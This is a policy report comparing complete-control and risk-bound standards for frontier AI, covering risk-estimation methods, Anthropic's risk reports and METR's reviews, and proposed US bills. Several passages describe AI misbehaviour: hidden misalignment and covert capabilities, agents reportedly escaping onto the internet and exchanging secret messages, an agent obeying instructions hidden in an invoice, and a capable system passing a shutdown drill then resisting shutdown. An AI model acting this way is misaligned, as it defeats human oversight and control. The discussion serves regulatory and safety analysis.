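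### Estimates from experts

Researchers have made the most progress with cybercrime, which has a longer record than other AI risks. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that Malcolm Murray and others published in 2025. Analysts choose a typical attack and break it down into the number of attempts, the chance that each step works, and the damage. They first estimate these figures for attacks without AI. Experts then use a model's scores on hacking tests to estimate how much the model would change each figure. A computer picks a random value from each range of estimates, combines the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

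Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on small companies. If 2% succeed and each success costs $100,000, the damage is $2 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $4.5 million, so AI adds $2.5 million.

Researchers applied the method to nine models of cyber risk in 2025, according to Ziosi and colleagues. They found that AI increased the risk across different types of attack, in some cases by giving attackers new abilities and in others by letting them attack more often or letting less skilled people take part.

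The method's developers also tried using language models as experts, because few people understand both AI and the relevant crime. This saves money but can be circular, since a language model would be helping to judge the danger of systems like itself. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report similarly has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probabilities for each one depend on the variables that lead to it. In a model of phishing, for example, the chance that a victim clicks might depend on how convincing the message is and whether a filter marks it as suspicious. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities throughout the network. The network handles linked steps better than multiplying separate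 estimates, but it needs many more numbers. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others like it needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

Critics object that no AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check these estimates against past failures. Supporters reply that records exist for some of the individual steps. In early 2025, for instance, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Cases like this can improve estimates of what unskilled attackers can do, although incident databases often omit which AI system an attacker used or how much it helped.

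The reply is only partly convincing, because good data on each step do not show that the steps fit together correctly. The experts at the workshop could not resolve this. They suggested partial checks, such as changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes, or building several risk models and comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most. That would help a developer choose a safeguard, but a regulator enforcing a threshold needs to know the total.

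### Baselines that drift

People commit fraud and hack into computers without AI, so Koessler and colleagues would usually limit how much a model adds to the risk from such crimes. They would measure the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The result also depends on the baseline a developer uses. It could compare its new model with a world without AI, its own previous model, or competitors' models, and the last two comparisons will usually make the added risk look smaller.

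Many company policies make one of these easier comparisons. In the paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each model with earlier AI can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but the final risk is 2.6 times the original. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in comparisons with competitors, since each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

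A regulator could keep the baseline from drifting by fixing it at the level of harm before people used these models widely. As more criminals use AI, though, it will become harder to estimate what they could have done without it. Researchers may have to recruit volunteers and compare how well they do with and without a model.

Companies also have a reasonable argument for comparing their models with existing ones, since withholding a new model protects hardly anybody if anyone can download one that gives the same help. A regulator may therefore need figures for both the risk that one release adds to what is already available and the total risk from all models, measured against the fixed baseline.

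### False precision and the margin

A figure such as one in 10,000 can look more exact than the guesses behind it. Some experts at the workshop doubted that complicated risk models were worthwhile with the data now available, because a long chain of poorly supported estimates can give a false sense of accuracy.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands to address this problem. In the worked example, an assessor might report only that the risk is probably between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Describing the risk in words would hide the uncertainty without reducing it. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice accepts a risk score such as "moderate". Two developers could use that word for risks that differ a hundredfold.

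The developer then needs a margin between its estimate and the limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that under the Code the margin should allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and people getting round the safeguards. With a tenfold margin, a developer facing a limit of one in 100,000 would have to show that the risk is below one in a million.

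Even that margin may be too small. Workshop participants warned that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because analysts include only the scenarios they have thought of. Compliance with a threshold requires an upper bound, so the margin must also cover missing scenarios and the chance that the whole analysis is wrong. No formula gives the right size. Once a regulator had enough earlier estimates to compare, it could look at how far off they were and require a margin at least that large.

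### The safety case

The developer sets out all of this in a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers there and in other industries start the document early in development and keep revising it until they retire the system.

Feakins and colleagues complain that most safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of release and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. They point out that engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by how it performs in tests. In the water-supply example, a developer following this approach would record what it removed from the training data, how it trained the model to refuse, what its filters still missed, and who accepted the remaining risk.

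A company can also write a safety case mainly to justify a decision it has already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Updating the safety case regularly reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because the company can revise the argument each time to reach the same conclusion. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

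Another problem arises if the worst possible harm has no upper limit. Feakins and colleagues say that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then put the risk over any threshold, and probabilistic assurance would become a complete-control standard. They answer this problem with ALARP, the British rule that excuses operators from grossly disproportionate costs.

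That answer works only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe, because no cost is disproportionate to removing an infinite risk. One way to do this is to count deaths. A one in a million chance per year of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths a year. The figure would be much larger if it included future generations, and whether to include them is a moral question. Alternatively, a regulator could limit the probability of the worst class of outcome, as aviation regulators do, without multiplying it by the number of deaths.

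### Anthropic's estimates and METR's reviews

Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind about its own models, stating the conclusions in words rather than numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that misaligned models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. They called it "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company rated the risk from misalignment "low". A reader can't tell from these words whether the estimated risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

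The August report divides the argument about misalignment into eight main claims, some of which resemble the links in the worked example. Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they do, it thinks the resulting catastrophe is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Suppose, as a simplification, that a catastrophe requires the first two to occur and mitigation to fail. One reader might take the words to mean 5%, 1% and a 70% chance of mitigation. The risk would then be 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.015%. Another might read them as 20%, 10% and 55%, which gives a risk of 0.9%, 60 times as high. Anthropic did not make this calculation, but it illustrates how much the result depends on how a reader interprets the wording.

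METR has reviewed parts of these reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version and updated its review to cover the changes.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

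Suppose, for illustration, that the company's methods produce a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially saw a 10% chance that the risk was high should still see about a 7% chance after seeing a "low" rating. A favourable rating is weak evidence whenever a dangerous model would probably have received it too. If the estimate is low mainly because the model has limited capabilities, that reason weakens as models become more capable.

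Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But METR described the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. The internal report contained examples missing from the public version, which led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, but could publish less of the evidence. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day,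 METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A model can therefore reach a capability threshold while the estimated risk is still low, because the threshold is meant to give warning.

Ziosi and colleagues note that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chooses and pays the assessor and may be able to block unfavorable findings. Proposed remedies include having a regulator keep a list of auditors and rotate them among companies, and giving auditors a legal right to publish critical findings. A regulator could also read the redacted evidence itself, so that trade secrets are protected but the public doesn't have to rely entirely on the company and the reviewer it chose.

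### Updating the estimate

A developer would have to redo the calculation when it changed the model, gave it new tools or learned of a new jailbreak. It would also have to check that its safeguards were still working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous content. Any risk estimate made during those months that assumed full protection would have been too low.

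Real-world evidence should change the numbers too, but a year without incidents usually changes them only slightly. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of an attempted poisoning is equally likely to be 10%, 1% or 0.1%, which gives an average of 3.7%. After a year without an attempt, the average falls only to 3.5%. If an attempt happens, it rises to 9.1%, because the attempt makes the 10% figure far more believable than the others. A developer therefore couldn't justify removing safeguards on the basis of one year without an attempt.

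## What each standard would permit

A risk estimate limits what a developer may do only if a rule depends on the estimate. The choice of rule matters more for some systems than others, as five cases show: a chat assistant that rarely gives forbidden help, an agent with access to a company's accounts, a release of model weights, a model that automates its developer's AI research, and a system more capable than people at nearly everything.

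Suppose the developer carries the burden of proof under both complete control and the risk bound. Suppose also that, under the risk bound, the regulator sets a yearly limit on risk, and the developer must show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. The mixture applies pass-or-fail rules to a few things an inspector can check, such as an off switch, and a risk bound to most of the rest.

| Case | Complete control | Risk bound | Mixture |
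|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant that rarely gives forbidden help | No. One bad answer is a breach. | Yes, if its filters are good enough that very few bad answers lead to harm | Yes, on the same condition, if the filters are always on |
| Agent with access to a company's accounts | No. One wrong payment is a breach. | Yes, if the likely losses are small | Yes, with fixed caps on what it can spend and reach |
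| Release of weights | No, for any capable model. Nobody can control the copies. | Yes, for models whose altered copies would add little risk | Yes, below a capability threshold |
| Internal use of a model that automates AI research | No. Nobody can promise that it will never exceed its instructions. | Probably not. Nobody can estimate the risk well enough. | Yes, at a limited pace |
| System more capable than people at nearly everything | No | No, until much better evidence exists | No, until an independent authority accepts such evidence |

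### The chat assistant and the agent

Suppose an assistant answers a billion requests a day and one in ten million of its answers gives real help with a poisoning. That makes 100 such answers a day, so a developer held to complete control would almost certainly breach the standard within an hour.

Under the risk bound, whether the developer could sell the assistant depends on what people do with its 36,500 bad answers a year. Most would probably go to students, novelists and testers. Suppose one in a million reaches someone who acts on it, and one in 1,000 of those attempts kills ten or more people because of the help. The yearly chance of such a poisoning is then about one in 27,000, which is too high if the limit is one in 100,000. A filter that stopped 99% of the bad answers, even when people kept trying, would lower the chance to about one in 2.7 million. If the true chance were 26 times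 higher, which was the margin of error in the earlier worked example, it would still be just under the limit. The developer could therefore sell the assistant with the filter, although it would still give about one bad answer a day.

The mixed standard adds to the risk bound a rule that the filter must never be off. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers would breach that rule even if nobody had exploited the gap. Under a risk bound alone, the company would have to redo its risk estimate.

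The agent is a better fit for fixed rules. Suppose it pays a company's suppliers 10,000 times a year and gets one payment in 5,000 wrong, at an average cost of $500. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, which many companies would accept. But an average from ordinary use doesn't predict the loss if a criminal hides instructions in an invoice and the agent follows them. Software outside the model can block any payment above $1,000, any payment to a new supplier and any payment that would take the daily total above $20,000. The company then can't lose more than $20,000 in a day through payments, whatever the model does. The daily limit is necessary because an agent could split one large payment into many small ones.

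Payment caps don't protect anyone outside the company. The announcement of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. To prevent that, the fixed rules would also have to limit which networks an agent can reach.

### The release of weights

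In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which led to a dispute over released weights. The startup incubator Y Combinator called a compulsory kill switch a "de facto ban" on open-source AI, according to GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”*. The bill's final text addressed this objection by applying the requirement only to copies that the developer controlled. A complete-control standard couldn't make that exception without leaving out most copies of a released model.

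Under a risk bound, the developer has to consider later years too. Suppose altered copies of a model add a one in a million chance of a mass poisoning in the first year, and better tools double that chance every year. The added risk passes one in 100,000 in the fifth year. A developer could withdraw a hosted model before then, but not released weights. The added risk could also fall if other open models came to offer the same help.

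A mixture of the two standards can't require an off switch for every copy of a model without banning all releases of model weights. It could instead require outside testers to remove a model's safeguards, retrain it for a harmful task and measure how capable it becomes. The developer could release the weights if the retrained model stayed below a capability threshold.

### Automated research and superhuman systems

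A model that automates AI research might do most of its harm through a later model it helps build. Estimating the risk would require good figures, which nobody has, for the chance that the later model is dangerous, the chance that nobody notices in time, and the damage it would then do.

Faster research also uses up safety margins sooner. Reason reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was used in the research. If progress is twice as fast, a margin meant to cover a year of improvements lasts six months. The mixture therefore relies on fixed limits here, such as the computing cap and waiting period in California's SB 27.

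Developers' best current argument is that their models have limited abilities, and METR's October review accepted Anthropic's "low" rating mainly for that reason. Developers couldn't make that argument about a system more capable than people at nearly everything. A shutdown drill would also prove less, since a system that could outplan its inspectors might pass the drill and later resist a real order to shut down.

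### When neither side can prove its case

In the poisoning calculation, the true risk could plausibly be up to 26 times higher or lower than the estimate. If the limit is one in 100,000, the developer can prove compliance only if its estimate is below about one in 2.6 million. A regulator can prove a breach only if the estimate is above about one in 3,800. Between those figures, neither can prove its case, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

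The gap widens quickly as risk estimates become less certain. For automated research, an estimate might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. Neither side could then prove whether a system with an estimated risk between one in 100 million and one in 100 was above or below the limit.

If the developer must prove that the risk is below the limit, the risk standard forbids automated research and superhuman systems, just as complete control does. It may also forbid the chat assistant if the developer can't show how well its filter works. If the regulator must instead prove that a system is dangerous, the risk standard permits nearly everything, including a superhuman system that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

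Sanders and Casar's bill would put the burden on companies. They would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Anthropic's leaked draft would put the burden on the government. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), an evaluator that found an imminent risk would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model under the draft. Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

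A standard can also set a burden that developers have some hope of meeting. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban and prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under Aguirre's version, companies could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems once they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough control. Marcus likes that this gives companies an incentive to do the necessary research, whereas only Congress could lift a permanent ban. But the wording doesn't quantify "high assurance", so the authority would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

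### Why some risks may deserve a ban

Reactors and aircraft became safer partly because engineers studied accidents and changed the designs. That method fails if people can't recover from the first accident. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports Sanders and Casar's bill, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

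Small risks of this kind also add up. Suppose ten developers each release five models a year, and each release has an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The risk from one release might look tolerable, but after ten years and 500 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39%.

Supporters of strict rules also have good reason to distrust developers' risk estimates. Suppose a developer calculates a risk by multiplying three numbers, and each number it picks is a third of what a neutral expert would choose. The developer might be able to defend each choice, but its result would be 27 times lower than the expert's. It makes money if the result is low, and it holds most of the information outsiders would need to correct it. A ban on a class of system gives developers less to adjust, although they would still argue about which systems belong to the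 class.

Voluntary limits have not reassured the bill's sponsors. In their announcement, they list earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if it advanced faster than their safeguards, and complain that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep them. Casar told reporters that letting companies follow their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call.

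The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, is a precedent for this distrust. Touzet and colleagues report that the programme doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead produce observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can check, and without them the Navy won't certify the submarine, however good the work was. The Navy started the programme after USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, and has not lost a certified submarine since.

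SUBSAFE covers a narrow physical property. Engineers can test steel, welds and valves against known pressures. The programme supports strict rules for things an inspector can measure, such as whether a shutdown works, but it doesn't help with certifying everything a language model might write.

### What a strict rule would forbid

A strict rule may ban products that people already use. Reason points out that the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act said in a September press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as banned traits. A model that automates research has the second trait whether or not it "greatly" accelerates the work. By the sponsors' description, then, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built.

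Other traits on the list could apply even more broadly. Roll Call says they include the capacity to deceive people and to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On a broad reading, a chat assistant that can bluff in a card game has the capacity to deceive. A court might read the words more narrowly, but a company facing criminal penalties may not want to rely on that.

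Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is less persuasive, because preventive laws generally work this way. The FDA, for example, requires evidence that a new drug is safe before it can be sold.

A ban on an ability can also remove its useful applications. The president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake" and argued in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower families' costs. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and said the bill would not pause all AI. Whether the ban is compatible with this progress depends on how much of the progress needs the most capable general models. The ban would probably not cover a narrow system that predicts how proteins fold.

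If a rule put nearly every developer in breach, officials would effectively choose which ones to punish. Marcus warns that the bill is naive about the difficulty of measuring AI and would let authoritarians game its rules. For example, they could prosecute a company that had criticised the government and ignore the same ability in a pro-government rival's model. Officials would have some discretion under a risk bound too, since they could challenge one company's estimate and accept another's. But a company could at least compare its published estimate with its rival's.

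Complete control may also reward developers for not looking for failures. Anthropic found a fourth serious cybersecurity incident after widening its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. Under a complete-control standard, the wider search would have exposed Anthropic to another penalty. Suppose the penalty is $1 million per failure and outsiders discover one hidden failure in ten. A developer with ten failures would pay $10 million if it found and reported them all, but about $1 million on average if it never looked. To reverse this incentive, the penalty for an unreported failure would have to be more than ten times the penalty for a reported one.

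US aviation regulators partly solve this problem by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot files a safety report within ten days. An AI regulator could do the same, but the standard would then punish developers more for hiding failures than for the failures themselves.

Discouraging tests would be especially harmful while so little is known about the risks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, may be to help the public and policymakers understand those risks. They also think dangerous traits are still too poorly defined and too disputed to serve as legal triggers, and will be hardest to detect during training, when they are most likely to appear.

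### What a risk bound allows

A risk bound puts different harms on one scale. Suppose a shop's AI assistant gives the wrong opening hours 1,000 times a year, while a chemistry assistant has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill ten people. The shop's assistant looks much worse if a regulator counts failures, but its expected death toll is zero, while the chemistry assistant's is one per century. A regulator can also use this scale to compare safeguards, such as whether a better filter would save more lives than a delayed release.

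Probabilistic assurance allows a regulator to weigh benefits against harms. Suppose a medical chatbot would prevent 500 deaths a year by spotting serious illnesses early, but cause five by missing others. Complete control would ban the chatbot because of those five deaths. A simple limit on deaths could also ban it, so the regulator would have to consider the benefit when setting the limit, as the FDA does for cancer drugs.

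Critics find it distasteful to state such a limit at all. In October 2026 they accused Anthropic of setting an acceptable number of deaths. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it could foresee an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Truthdig ran the headline *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026), and Tech Times UK reports complaints that the draft would let companies "dictate acceptable body counts".

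The charge is partly right. A model that was certain to kill 40 people and injure nobody else would fall below the casualty threshold for the draft's blocking power. But the threshold limits one government power and doesn't make those deaths lawful. Tech Times UK cautions against assuming that the government would have no other legal way to respond. In California's SB 53, the same two figures define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess, so they create duties for companies instead of limiting the government.

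Anthropic's draft specifies a severity but no probability or level of confidence, so it isn't a full risk bound either. A full bound would still imply some expected deaths. For example, a one in 100,000 yearly chance of killing ten people amounts to one expected death every 10,000 years. Banning a useful system can also lead to deaths, for instance by delaying a treatment, although the law doesn't have to state how many.

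The critics have a better case about who sets the threshold. A company that writes the threshold for its own regulation will probably choose a convenient one. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text turned the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what it wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks this reply missed the central problem. A legislature could keep the risk bound and avoid the conflict of interest by setting the threshold itself or having an independent regulator do so.

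### How other industries combine the two

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, found both kinds of rule in all five industries they studied, in different proportions. Submarine certification is almost entirely deterministic, but engineers have used probabilities to study new hazards such as lithium-ion battery fires. Finance is mostly probabilistic. A bank might calculate a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day, but that figure doesn't measure how much it could lose on the other 5% of days. Regulators therefore also make banks show how they would cope with specified disasters, such as a severe recession.

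Safety regulation in nuclear power and aviation starts with fixed requirements and uses probabilities to look for risks those requirements miss. For example, an airliner must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. In cybersecurity, engineers commonly score known weaknesses by severity and largely ignore the likelihood of attack, while insurers want estimates of yearly losses.

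Touzet and colleagues propose a similar mixture for AI. Developers would model risks, and in one version of the proposal, regulators would compare the results with preset limits. For the most severe harms, Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability "must be zero" and that developers should have to supply deterministic proof of safety.

Proponents of probabilistic assurance acknowledge that developers can't provide it yet. Nobody can write a complete and stable list of possible accidents for a general-purpose model. A model may also find a way around a well-defined rule, and nobody can safely test a catastrophic loss of control by causing one. Proponents therefore want more research into systems that people can verify.

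Five industries are a small sample, and the fact that they all use both kinds of rule doesn't prove that the combination made them safe. Their fixed rules also don't reduce the probability of failure to zero. A reactor that passes the pipe-break test can still melt down another way. For AI, fixed rules would therefore work best on mechanisms and named actions, with a risk bound for behaviour they don't cover.

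### A mixed standard for AI

The table sets out one possible mixture, with illustrative time limits.

| Rule | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can shut down every copy it runs within ten minutes | Absolute | Unannounced drills ordered by an inspector |
| Agents cannot take listed actions, such as paying a new supplier or changing their own permissions | Absolute | Inspection of the blocking software; attempts by hired attackers to get round it |
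| No model runs without monitoring, even in internal tests | Absolute | Continuous records |
| No single safeguard's failure leads to catastrophe in a named set of attacks | Absolute | Tests with each safeguard switched off in turn |
| The developer reports every serious failure it finds within a day | Absolute | Inspectors' comparison of reports with the developer's records |
| The developer does not release weights above a capability threshold | Absolute | Outside tests of a retrained copy without safeguards |
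| AI systems do only a limited share of AI research | Absolute, until someone can estimate the risk | Records of computing power |
| Forbidden answers rarely lead to mass deaths | Bounded | Tests, usage records and expert estimates, with a margin for error |
| Agents rarely take unauthorised actions that the blocking software does not cover | Bounded | Failure rates in real use, for each type of task |

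An inspector can check each absolute rule without deciding whether the model is safe overall. A failed shutdown drill is a breach even if nobody needed to shut the model down that day. A forbidden answer from the model leads to a review, and counts as a breach only if the review shows that the risk is over the limit or that the developer broke one of the absolute rules.

The regulator could assign the burden of proof according to whether the harm can be repaired. For a wrong payment, the regulator would have to show that losses were too high, because the company can recover the money or claim on insurance. For a mass poisoning, the developer would have to show that the risk was low enough. For a superhuman system, the developer would have to meet something like Aguirre's test of high assurance, so this mixed standard would forbid such a system for now.

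To keep small risks from adding up, the regulator could set one limit for the whole industry. If it allowed a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass poisoning and divided that equally among ten developers, each would get one in 100,000. An eleventh company could enter only if the others gave up part of their shares. Established companies might use this requirement to keep out competitors.

The regulator would also have to decide which developers the rules cover. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below that line, although it was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models of 2024. They recommend instead covering companies that spend above a set amount each year on AI research or computing, and they expected such a rule to include only five to ten American firms.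 It would miss a small company that developed a dangerous ability cheaply, so the regulator would probably also need the power to add a company after a worrying test result.

The absolute rules would need regular revision as well. Fukushima's designers met a fixed requirement, but it assumed a tsunami less than half as high as the one that hit the plant. An AI regulator could add a new named attack to the rules after each serious incident. It could also pay a separate team to argue that a system is unsafe before it approves the developer's case.
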